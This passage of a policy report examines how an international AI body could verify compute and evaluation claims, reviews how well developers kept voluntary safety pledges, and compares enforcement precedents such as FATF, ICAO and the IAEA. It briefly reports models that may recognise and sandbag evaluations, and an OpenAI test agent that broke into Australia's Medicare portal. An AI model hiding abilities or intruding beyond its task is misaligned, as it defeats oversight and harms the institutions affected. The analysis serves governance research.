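At about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, the extra electricity represents 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings Tarn's total to about 1.06 × 10²⁶. If the reading is accurate to within 5%, the total is between 1.01 × 10²⁶ and 1.11 × 10²⁶, so it is over the threshold. If the reading is accurate only to within 20%, measurement error could explain the whole discrepancy.

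Even the better meter would give the body grounds to question Tarn, but not yet to rule on its compliance. Tarn may have rented the chips out or used them to serve its own customers. The value of E also depends on the work the chips were doing. Chips generating text often run well below the speed they reach in training, and at a quarter of that speed the 26 days would add only 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving Tarn under the threshold. Training also complicates the count, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. That gap can be innocent, but a developer could also use it to hide work.

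The body would therefore ask Tarn what the chips were doing, request the logs for those weeks, and repeat a sample of the work Tarn said it had run. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that supports a standing commission of experts to resolve ambiguities like this one.

### Why evaluation claims are harder to check

A given number of chips cannot do more than their peak speed allows, so the body can always work out the most compute Tarn could have used. Evaluations don't set a similar limit on what a model can do, because a model that fails a hacking test today might pass it next week with a better team of evaluators.

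Evidence about compute also accumulates outside the developer's control, in rental contracts and electricity bills, while evidence about an evaluation mostly sits on the developer's own machines. The model may also recognise the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that if a model conceals a dangerous ability and nobody notices, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators increasingly need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. That access is a much bigger request than a power reading.

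Outside evaluators interviewed by NPR were cautious even about honest tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that testing whole systems, or several AI agents together, adds sources of variation.

Evaluations can be repeated later, whereas electricity use has to be metered as it happens. If Tarn keeps a copy of its model, a better test next year can correct this year's score. A rule requiring developers to keep the exact versions they tested would therefore be cheap and useful.

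### Protecting secrets

Governments will not accept verification if inspectors can take a model's weights. Developers fear theft of their code, evaluators fear that developers will see the test questions and train for them, and both fear that the inspection equipment will be used to spy on them.

One proposal is to run the test on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. Tarn would provide its encrypted model, and the evaluator would provide the questions. The evaluator would also supply and secure the machines, while Tarn would control the building and check everything that left it. The cluster would release only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". A pass or fail is one bit, and a full list of results on a 200-item test is at most 200 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle it out through the scores.

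Another approach is confidential computing, in which security features in the chip keep data hidden even from whoever operates the chip. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. It is doubtful that it would withstand attacks by a government. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 alone Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and rival AMD's versions of this and related technology.

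Sensors and taps raise the fear of spying most directly. Baker and colleagues suggest that states agree on one simple, public design, take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden parts, and keep every device off the internet. Inspectors would read the logs on site with the owner's staff present, as IAEA inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspecting the data centres does not expose the military sites.

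Neutral inspectors may be easier to trust than a rival country's officials, but they would have no intelligence service of their own. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so the body would need a way to receive such intelligence and check it without relying on a single government's claims.

Secrecy also makes interpretation more urgent. If the only result released from the guarded cluster is that Tarn's model passed, other governments cannot tell how many attempts the model had or how hard the evaluator tried to bring out its best performance. The simplest remedy is to agree on both before the test.

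## Have AI developers and governments kept the commitments they already share?

Almost nobody has had the job of checking whether AI developers and governments keep the commitments they already share, so there is little evidence. In the fullest study of one set of promises, researchers found public evidence that the average company had met 53% of the study's measures. The pledges made in 2026 are too recent to judge.

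| Commitment | Who promised | Who checks? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023–24 | 16 companies | Nobody | Average score of 53% from outside researchers |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Nobody | 12 safety frameworks by March 2025 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | Any organisation that volunteers | Nobody; the OECD collects the reports | 20 reports in the first round |
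| US testing framework, August 2026 | Nobody; developers may take part | The US government assesses hacking ability | Framework still unpublished in September |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | An auditor that each company hires | First deadline is 31 December |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies | Nobody | None yet |

### The White House pledges

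Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Among other things, they agreed to let insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

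The White House set up no way to monitor the voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made to it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30, and Apple lowest, with 4. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with a government.

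Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits its other figures. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none met all three measures, so the other five could have met at most two each, for 10 of 48 points, or about 21%.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings, so a company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero for that. Some scores were also generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make any. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores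 also don't show that the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but they may have done so anyway because it is good marketing.

Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), compared with the roughly 50% agreement that random guessing would have produced. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as "protecting children".

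The scope of the pledges also changed. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that trailed the leaders might have had no obligations under the first version but substantial ones under the second. The companies said they would keep the pledges until regulations covering the same issues came into force. California's SB 53 now covers some of those issues, but no one has the authority to decide whether that ended the pledges.

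### Seoul and Hiroshima

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

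This was an unusually easy promise to check, because it required a public document by a known date. METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, or 60% of the 20 signatories. The summit itself did little to review them. Companies presented their frameworks at side events in Paris hotels, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

Governments made a related promise in the Seoul ministerial statement, where they recognised a role for themselves in setting up risk-management frameworks and identifying thresholds, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*. They have not agreed on any common thresholds since.

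Companies promised to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. Whether they have followed them is much harder to judge, because each company wrote its own thresholds and can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Signatories also had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders were involved in assessing whether they followed their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that none were.

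Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a safety summary about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. The signatories had nobody to rule on whether an "experimental" release counts as a release, which is an ordinary question of interpretation.

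The G7 countries' Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct in 2023 that lists 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI. Companies had signed the White House pledges but did not sign this code. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a permanent intergovernmental body with its own staff in Paris, opened a reporting framework for the code. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese telecoms and electronics companies.

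The OECD asks all respondents the same questions and publishes the answers in one place, which makes them easier to compare than company blog posts. But respondents answer in their own words and describe their own tests, and the OECD does not audit the answers. Two companies can both report that they test for hacking ability when one has run a far harder test than the other. Organisations are supposed to update their reports every year, so readers can see when a company has changed its account, but not whether either version was true.

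### The pledges of 2026

The United States has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release to see whether they can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June and the White House finished it by its August deadline. The government invites developers to take part, so a company that declines breaks no promise. Testing a model's hacking ability also does not show whether its developer did what it said it would do.

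The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, comes closer to naming a checker. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed up to four layers of control:

- internal controls on dangerous abilities, and on models that get into systems they should not
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports

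Each company can apparently pick its own auditor. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and it has no penalties. Six auditors could therefore each use a different method and report to a different board.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a federal task force on AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal policy and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. This is a different job from checking whether the six companies keep to the accord.

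After the task force met the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date, so the first formal judgement on whether each company has kept the accord will come from its own board.

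How firm the promise is remains unclear. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that companies "should" adopt the four layers. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes closing lines in which the signatories describe themselves as "committed to doing this". A company and its critics could therefore disagree about whether skipping a layer breaks the promise, and each could cite wording in support.

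OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days does not breach AEF-1, which is a guide to what is "often necessary", and OpenAI had not promised 20. Still, this is one of the few cases in which an outsider published a number that anyone can compare with a written benchmark.

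The Paris call of 9 November has a wider membership and more detailed promises. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, and all but France's had already backed the Call for Control in September. Ten companies also signed, according to the Canadian government's list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the call and the White House accord. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of their governments is on the list.

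The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models, based on the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository. They also promised earlier warnings of serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers agreed to open their models to qualified independent experts. The fullest account, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), reports that signatories will only study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

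If the repository opens, it could improve comparability more than anything else on this list, because outsiders could see when a signatory had published nothing. Someone would still have to decide which results are "non-sensitive".

### How long Australia waited

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Williams (2026) reconstructs the sequence in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

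| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
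| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an early Information Age report, dated the breach to 18 June. According to the documents, it happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. The dates probably differ because it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI found the breach only through a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, and Australia's own systems had missed it. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. After OpenAI's email arrived, the news took another nine days to get from one agency to the prime minister's office. An international reporting centre might have shortened both of those delays, but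 it could not have reported the breach before anyone noticed it.

The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australian ministers called the impact relatively minor.

It is hard to say which promise OpenAI broke, if any. The 2023 pledges committed it to share information about safety concerns with governments but did not specify a deadline or which governments. Wang and colleagues credited two companies with keeping that promise, including OpenAI because of its agreement with the American safety institute, but Australia had no such agreement.

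California's 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But California's definition of a reportable incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so this one probably would not have qualified. Any report would also have gone to the Californian government, not the Australian government.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed their own incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The companies deserve credit for this, but the disclosures are hard to use for comparing developers. A company that searches billions of runs will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, so a low count may only mean a weak search.

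### Why promises fail

This record could result from weak promises, vague wording or the lack of anyone to check. Most of the commitments had all three problems, so the record cannot show how much each contributed. It does suggest that vagueness is not the whole explanation, because companies also appear to have fallen short on fairly concrete promises. Half showed no sign of a promised reward scheme for people who report flaws, and eight of the 20 Seoul signatories missed the deadline for their frameworks.

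The most useful comparison would keep the companies and the wording the same and vary only whether an independent office checks compliance. Suppose developers promise to tell an affected government within 72 hours of confirming an intrusion. Some governments rely on the developer's word, while others let an outside office inspect its logs. If developers report late only to the governments that rely on their word, inspection explains the difference. If they report late to all of them, the promise probably needs a penalty. Repeating the comparison with "promptly" instead of "within 72 hours" would show how much the wording matters.

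Europe offers a rough substitute for that experiment, which nobody is likely to run. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2026. The companies and the legal text are mostly the same before and after that date. Researchers could score the reports developers published in each period against one set of questions, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House pledges.

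Any improvement would be hard to credit to the Commission alone, because the incidents of summer 2026 gave every developer other reasons to be careful. The test would also involve a regulator that can impose fines, a power an international office might lack.

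## What could the body do about breaches, and would it work?

Suppose the body concludes from Tarn's electricity records that the imaginary developer passed the forty states' threshold without filing a report. The treaty binds Tarn's government, so the body would next have to establish what the government did. If it investigated and fined the company, it complied with the treaty, but if it ignored the violation, the state is also in breach and the body could respond in roughly seven ways.

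| Response | Who would decide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | The secretariat | IAEA staff ask states to explain gaps in their nuclear accounts |
| Technical help | The secretariat, with members' money | Aviation officials help states fix faults that audits find |
| Published compliance finding | A council of members, on the secretariat's evidence | The IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant in 2005 |
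| Lost privileges | All members, by a large majority | The chemical weapons body suspended Syria's vote in 2021 |
| Listing | All members, often by consensus | The grey and black lists for money laundering |
| Trade limits | Each government, under its own law | American licences for advanced chips |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | The body's council refers; the Security Council acts | Iran, 2006 |

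The steps are only roughly in order of severity, since a government might mind a public listing more than a lost vote. Staff could take the first two steps alone, and most cases should end there. If Tarn's lawyers honestly believed that writing practice problems was not training, a ruling and a late report would be enough. The later steps need governments to act, and the United States and China can each veto the last one.

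### Do states need help or punishment?

*On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) sets out one side of a long debate over how much the harsher steps matter. It argues that states mostly keep their agreements, and that lapses usually come from unclear texts, weak administration or events outside a government's control. The remedies it favors are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. It holds that sanctions are costly and work mainly against weak countries, and that only major powers can impose them alone.

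Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that this good record proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compared governments to school orchestras that make few mistakes because they play easy pieces. They argued that what matters is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

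Their model has two countries that each start with 100% tariffs. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation would sustain a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general, the more an agreement demands, the more punishment it needs.

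Filing a compute report costs a developer some staff time, so good compliance with a reporting rule would tell governments little about whether developers would obey an order to delay a release. The penalty needed to deter a calculating cheat can be worked out roughly:

L > G ÷ q

G is the gain from cheating, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is the loss if caught. Suppose skipping the agreed safeguards is worth $60 million to Tarn and the body would catch it 30% of the time. The penalty must then exceed $200 million to deter Tarn. If the body would catch it 90% of the time, the penalty need only exceed about $67 million, so better verification can replace much of the punishment. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter anyone in Tarn's position unless prosecutors could count many violations. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose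 model up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which exceeds $200 million when annual revenue is above about $6.7 billion.

Each school describes part of the AI problem. A compute or evaluation standard would produce many honest mistakes in its first years because the texts leave so much open. Deliberate breaches would become more likely as the rules began to delay profitable models. The European Commission combines the two approaches when a member state breaks EU law. It writes to the government, issues a formal opinion if that fails, and only then goes to court, where judges can eventually impose a fine.

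### What 224 studies found

The broadest test of whether treaties work is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022). Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically (Hoffman, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders). The main calculation used the 82 higher-quality studies.

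The studies measured very different things, from child labour to trade flows, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) before comparing six policy areas. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties had consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average.

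For treaties outside trade and finance, the team also tested procedures for complaints, enforcement, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. This is a concern for a body that would mostly collect reports and publish findings. Treaties negotiated in large forums also tended to do worse, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest this may be because negotiators weaken a text to accommodate more countries.

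The team planned its comparison of enforcement mechanisms in advance, in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so the result is less likely to be a chance finding among many comparisons. The evidence is still thin. The studies covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, out of more than 250,000, and researchers tend to study treaties that have usable data. A Z-statistic indicates how clearly a study detected an effect, which depends partly on sample size, so it is a poor guide to how large the effect was.

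The objection about easy pieces applies here too. States choose whether to include penalties, and they may do so mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or they may save penalties for the rules members are most tempted to break, which would make enforcement look less effective. Nautilus also reports that enforcement made no difference among trade and finance treaties, the ones that worked. Traders and banks may have their own reasons to keep those rules.

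### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, in a short passage of their July 1989 Paris summit declaration. They asked France to call the first meeting and wanted a report by April 1990 (The American Presidency Project, *Paris Economic Summit*, 1989). Experts from 15 countries met the deadline, and the British government published their report on 19 April (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1990). FATF still has no founding treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards, according to Trager (2026), a co-author of the 2023 certification plan who now wants governments to copy FATF for AI. Lawfare puts FATF's staff at 65.

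FATF's rules consist of 40 Recommendations on matters such as how banks check their customers. Each may carry an interpretive note, which members adopt together and which counts as part of the standard. In October 2018, FATF amended a Recommendation to cover businesses that trade cryptocurrencies. In June 2019 it added a note explaining what this required, including that these businesses pass on the names of sender and recipient for transfers above $1,000. Members had settled a contested technical question in eight months without a court or a new treaty. Countries have taken much longer to apply the rules. In October 2026 FATF agreed to speed up a review of gaps in how countries carry them out, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

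Teams of experts from other countries and international organisations check each FATF member's laws, then visit to see whether the laws have any effect. The members discuss the draft report before publishing it. FATF has adopted the first two reports of a new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, and countries now have three years to act on the most important recommendations (FATF 2025).

A country with enough failing grades can be listed after being given time to show progress. The grey list names countries that have agreed a plan to fix their faults by set dates. The black list names those with the worst faults, and FATF asks members to make their banks examine business with those countries more closely or, in extreme cases, to take countermeasures. In October 2026 the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, with countermeasures against the first two, as The National Law Review's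 *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports. Myanmar has until February 2027 to make progress before members consider countermeasures against it.

### Did listing change the law?

Listing appears to have changed laws quickly. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks treat the lists as a warning and move money out of listed countries, whose governments then comply. In a later talk on her book, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009 and more than 100 did six years later. Within five years of listing, almost every listed country had passed such a law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Countries that relied heavily on cross-border banking acted fastest.

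The comparison is somewhat biased in the list's favour, because FATF listed countries that lacked good laws and told them what to pass to get off it. Even so, the listed countries had the biggest problems and overtook the others.

It is less certain that banks punished listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) question this market explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. The original estimate was that cross-border bank liabilities fell by about 14%, but missing data had cut the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. With the full sample, the estimated fall is about 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Banks also consult many competing lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so FATF's verdict on a whole country may add little. If that is right, governments rewrote their laws to escape a punishment that mostly never came. An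 AI body could benefit from the same fear, but only until some government ignored a listing and faced no consequences.

Critics also complain that FATF rewards compliance on paper. It now grades results as well as laws, and The Tribune reports that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness. When researchers posed as bank customers with obvious warning signs, many banks were willing to serve them. Terrorist attacks fell after countries adopted strong laws, but Morse cautions that governments already worried about terrorism may also have been taking other measures.

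Poor countries also suffer much of the harm. Banks sometimes stop serving a small, risky market, which hurts people who depend on money from relatives abroad. Morse notes that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each, though other banking rules contributed to the decline. Small states ask why they need elaborate laws against a crime they rarely see.

The complaint most relevant to AI is that FATF treats powerful members leniently. Germany and Brazil were never listed, although they took longer to pass comprehensive terrorist-financing laws than some countries that were. FATF's 2016 review gave the United States the lowest grade for identifying who owns its companies, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners. FATF has adopted a new review of the United States, due for publication in December 2026.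 It has listed some middle powers that are members, including Türkiye and South Africa, and it suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put Russia on the black list. Members can therefore be listed, but the risk has been much lower for the countries whose banks give the lists their force.

### Aviation's scores

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, has audited how governments oversee air safety. Auditors work through several hundred questions, such as whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors, and a country's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The average is around 70%. ICAO publishes the scores, agrees on a plan of corrections with each government and helps poorer governments carry theirs out.

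A score of this kind can hide a serious fault. Suppose an AI audit had 150 applicable questions and a government failed only the one on whether anybody checks compute reports. The government would still score 99%. ICAO avoids this by having a separate category, the "significant safety concern", for faults that create an immediate risk. ICAO gives the government a short time to fix the fault and announces the concern publicly if the government fails to do so.

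Thailand received such a warning in June 2015 because its regulator had not properly certified its airlines. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so the penalties came from other governments. Japan and South Korea had already stopped new Thai charter flights that spring. In December, American officials downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand replaced its regulator, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The American downgrade lasted until April 2025.

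Other governments could act because the Chicago Convention of 1944, aviation's founding treaty, requires states to accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crew only if the rules behind them meet an agreed minimum. A government that falls below that minimum loses its right to this recognition without any vote on sanctions. Evaluation results could work the same way. Forty states, for example, could agree to accept each other's model tests, so that a developer tests once, and stop accepting tests from any government whose testing fails an audit. The loss would fall mainly on developers that sell abroad.

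Audits of governments still miss faults on the ground. South Korea has had one of the highest aviation audit scores in the world, yet 179 people died at Muan airport in December 2024 when an airliner landed on its belly and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway. One accident is not a fair test of a national system, but this one illustrates a limitation that the Basel reviews of banking rules share.

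### Iran and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has gone as far as reporting a country to the UN Security Council. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors investigated for three years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. The IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and voted 27 to 3 in February 2006 to report the case to the Security Council. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, 52 months after the revelation, which is longer than the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

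Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, going from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. American banking sanctions and a European oil embargo went well beyond what the Security Council required. They probably did more than the Council's own measures to bring Iran to the 2015 deal, which capped enrichment in return for sanctions relief. But the referral to the Council gave the American and European governments a legal finding and a shared purpose. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year.

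On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran non-compliant, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States followed on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The agency had last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at about 441 kg, which contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. At the end of 2025 inspectors still could not say where it was. The finding had not stopped the programme, and the inspectors lost access because of the military response.

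One part of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal is worth copying. Its drafters expected Russia or China to veto any return to sanctions, so they made sanctions return by default. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, although Russia and China reject their validity. An AI body could do the same without the Security Council by letting recognition of a country's tests expire every two years unless a majority of members renewed it. A powerful state could then not protect itself by blocking a decision.

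For an ordinary breach, referral would be slow and the two leading AI powers could stop it. It might still be useful after a disaster that alarmed both, or against a state with few allies on the Council.

### Who would act on an AI list?

FATF's lists depend on banks, which consult them because regulators fine banks that handle dirty money. Those fines came to close to $2 billion in 2021, according to Morse. For AI, the nearest equivalents to banks are chip makers and cloud companies, which already have to check some customers under American export rules. Governments would need to require these companies to consult the AI body's list and penalize those that ignore it, or the list would only publicize breaches.

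Another difference is that FATF could press dozens of small economies that needed foreign banks, while the most advanced AI developers work in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. An AI list would therefore have most force against middle-sized states that host large data centres with imported chips. These states matter because a developer could move a training run there to escape its own regulator. To avoid repeating FATF's harm to poor countries, the body could audit only states that host, say, more than 1,000 advanced chips in one place, which would exempt most countries.

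### What could governments withhold?

Trade limits work only if members control something the offender wants. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold chip-printing machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory chips, while Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials. These measures differ in how soon they would take effect and who else they would hurt.

| Withheld | Who controls it | When it would hurt | Who else pays |
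|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment and materials | A handful of exporting countries | After years | The exporters |
| Finished chips | Mainly the United States and Taiwan | After months, since installed chips keep working | Chip designers and factories |
| Cloud computing | Countries that host or own the data centres | Within days | The cloud company; other customers, if the ban covers a whole country |
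| Hosted models | The developer's home government | Within hours | Every user who is cut off |
| Published weights | Nobody, once they are out | Never | Nobody |

Refusing to sell Tarn 20,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost the seller $600 million in revenue. Cutting off the 20,000 chips that Tarn rents would cost the cloud company about $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. But when chips are scarce, both companies could find other customers within weeks, so the cost would be small. The cost grows when the target is a large country. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the US government restricted sales to China of a chip it had designed for that market. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China. The target can also retaliate, as China did in its 2025 trade dispute with Washington by restricting exports of rare-earth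 metals.

No exporting country wants to lose sales to a rival that keeps trading. If the Netherlands stopped shipments while Japan continued, the offender would switch suppliers where it could, and Dutch workers would be worse off. A shared list with a common starting date would let exporting countries act together and point to an agreed finding when their companies complained.

Withholding access would be easiest to justify against a single company. A ban on Tarn would spare its compliant competitors, although Tarn could rent computing power through a subsidiary unless cloud companies checked who controlled each customer. A ban on the whole country makes sense only when its government refuses to inspect or act. Cutting off hosted models should come last, because it would harm hospitals, schools and small businesses that had no part in the breach, and it might have little effect on a country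 with its own open-weight models.

A threat also loses force once governments have carried it out for other reasons. Chinese companies already face limits on advanced chips because of military and commercial rivalry, so the body could take little more from them. It would have more influence if companies could regain some access by complying, but governments that imposed the limits for security reasons may refuse to lift them on that basis.

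Lifting a penalty can be as hard as imposing one. Morse points out that companies often stay away from a country after sanctions end, as they did with Iran, because governments can't order private firms to return. FATF at least gives grey-listed countries a written plan and a procedure for leaving the list. An AI body that restricted chips or cloud services should tell the affected government, on the day the restriction begins, which reports, tests or inspections would end it.

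## Which designs have been proposed, and who would control them?

Proposals for an AI body fall into roughly five designs, which differ mainly in how much authority governments would hand over and who would hold it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of checks such a body could use. The mildest is self-reporting by states or developers. The body could also review whether each government has good rules and enforces them, or look for and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as the checks become more intrusive.

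The table compares the five designs. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the entry gives the most likely reading.

| | Agency with inspectors | Standards body that reviews states | Secretariat for the national institutes | Club of allies | Overlapping bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New treaty | Summit declaration, then national laws | None needed at first; a treaty to halt training | Agreement built on export controls | Mostly non-binding texts |
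| Members | The US and China, then everyone | Any state that adopts the standards | The Network's ten; a treaty would need China too | US allies, probably without China | Different for each body |
| Interpretive power | Staff propose; the US and China can each veto | Members decide together | Institutes set the threshold and how to count | Agency drafts, members agree | Nobody can bind the other bodies |
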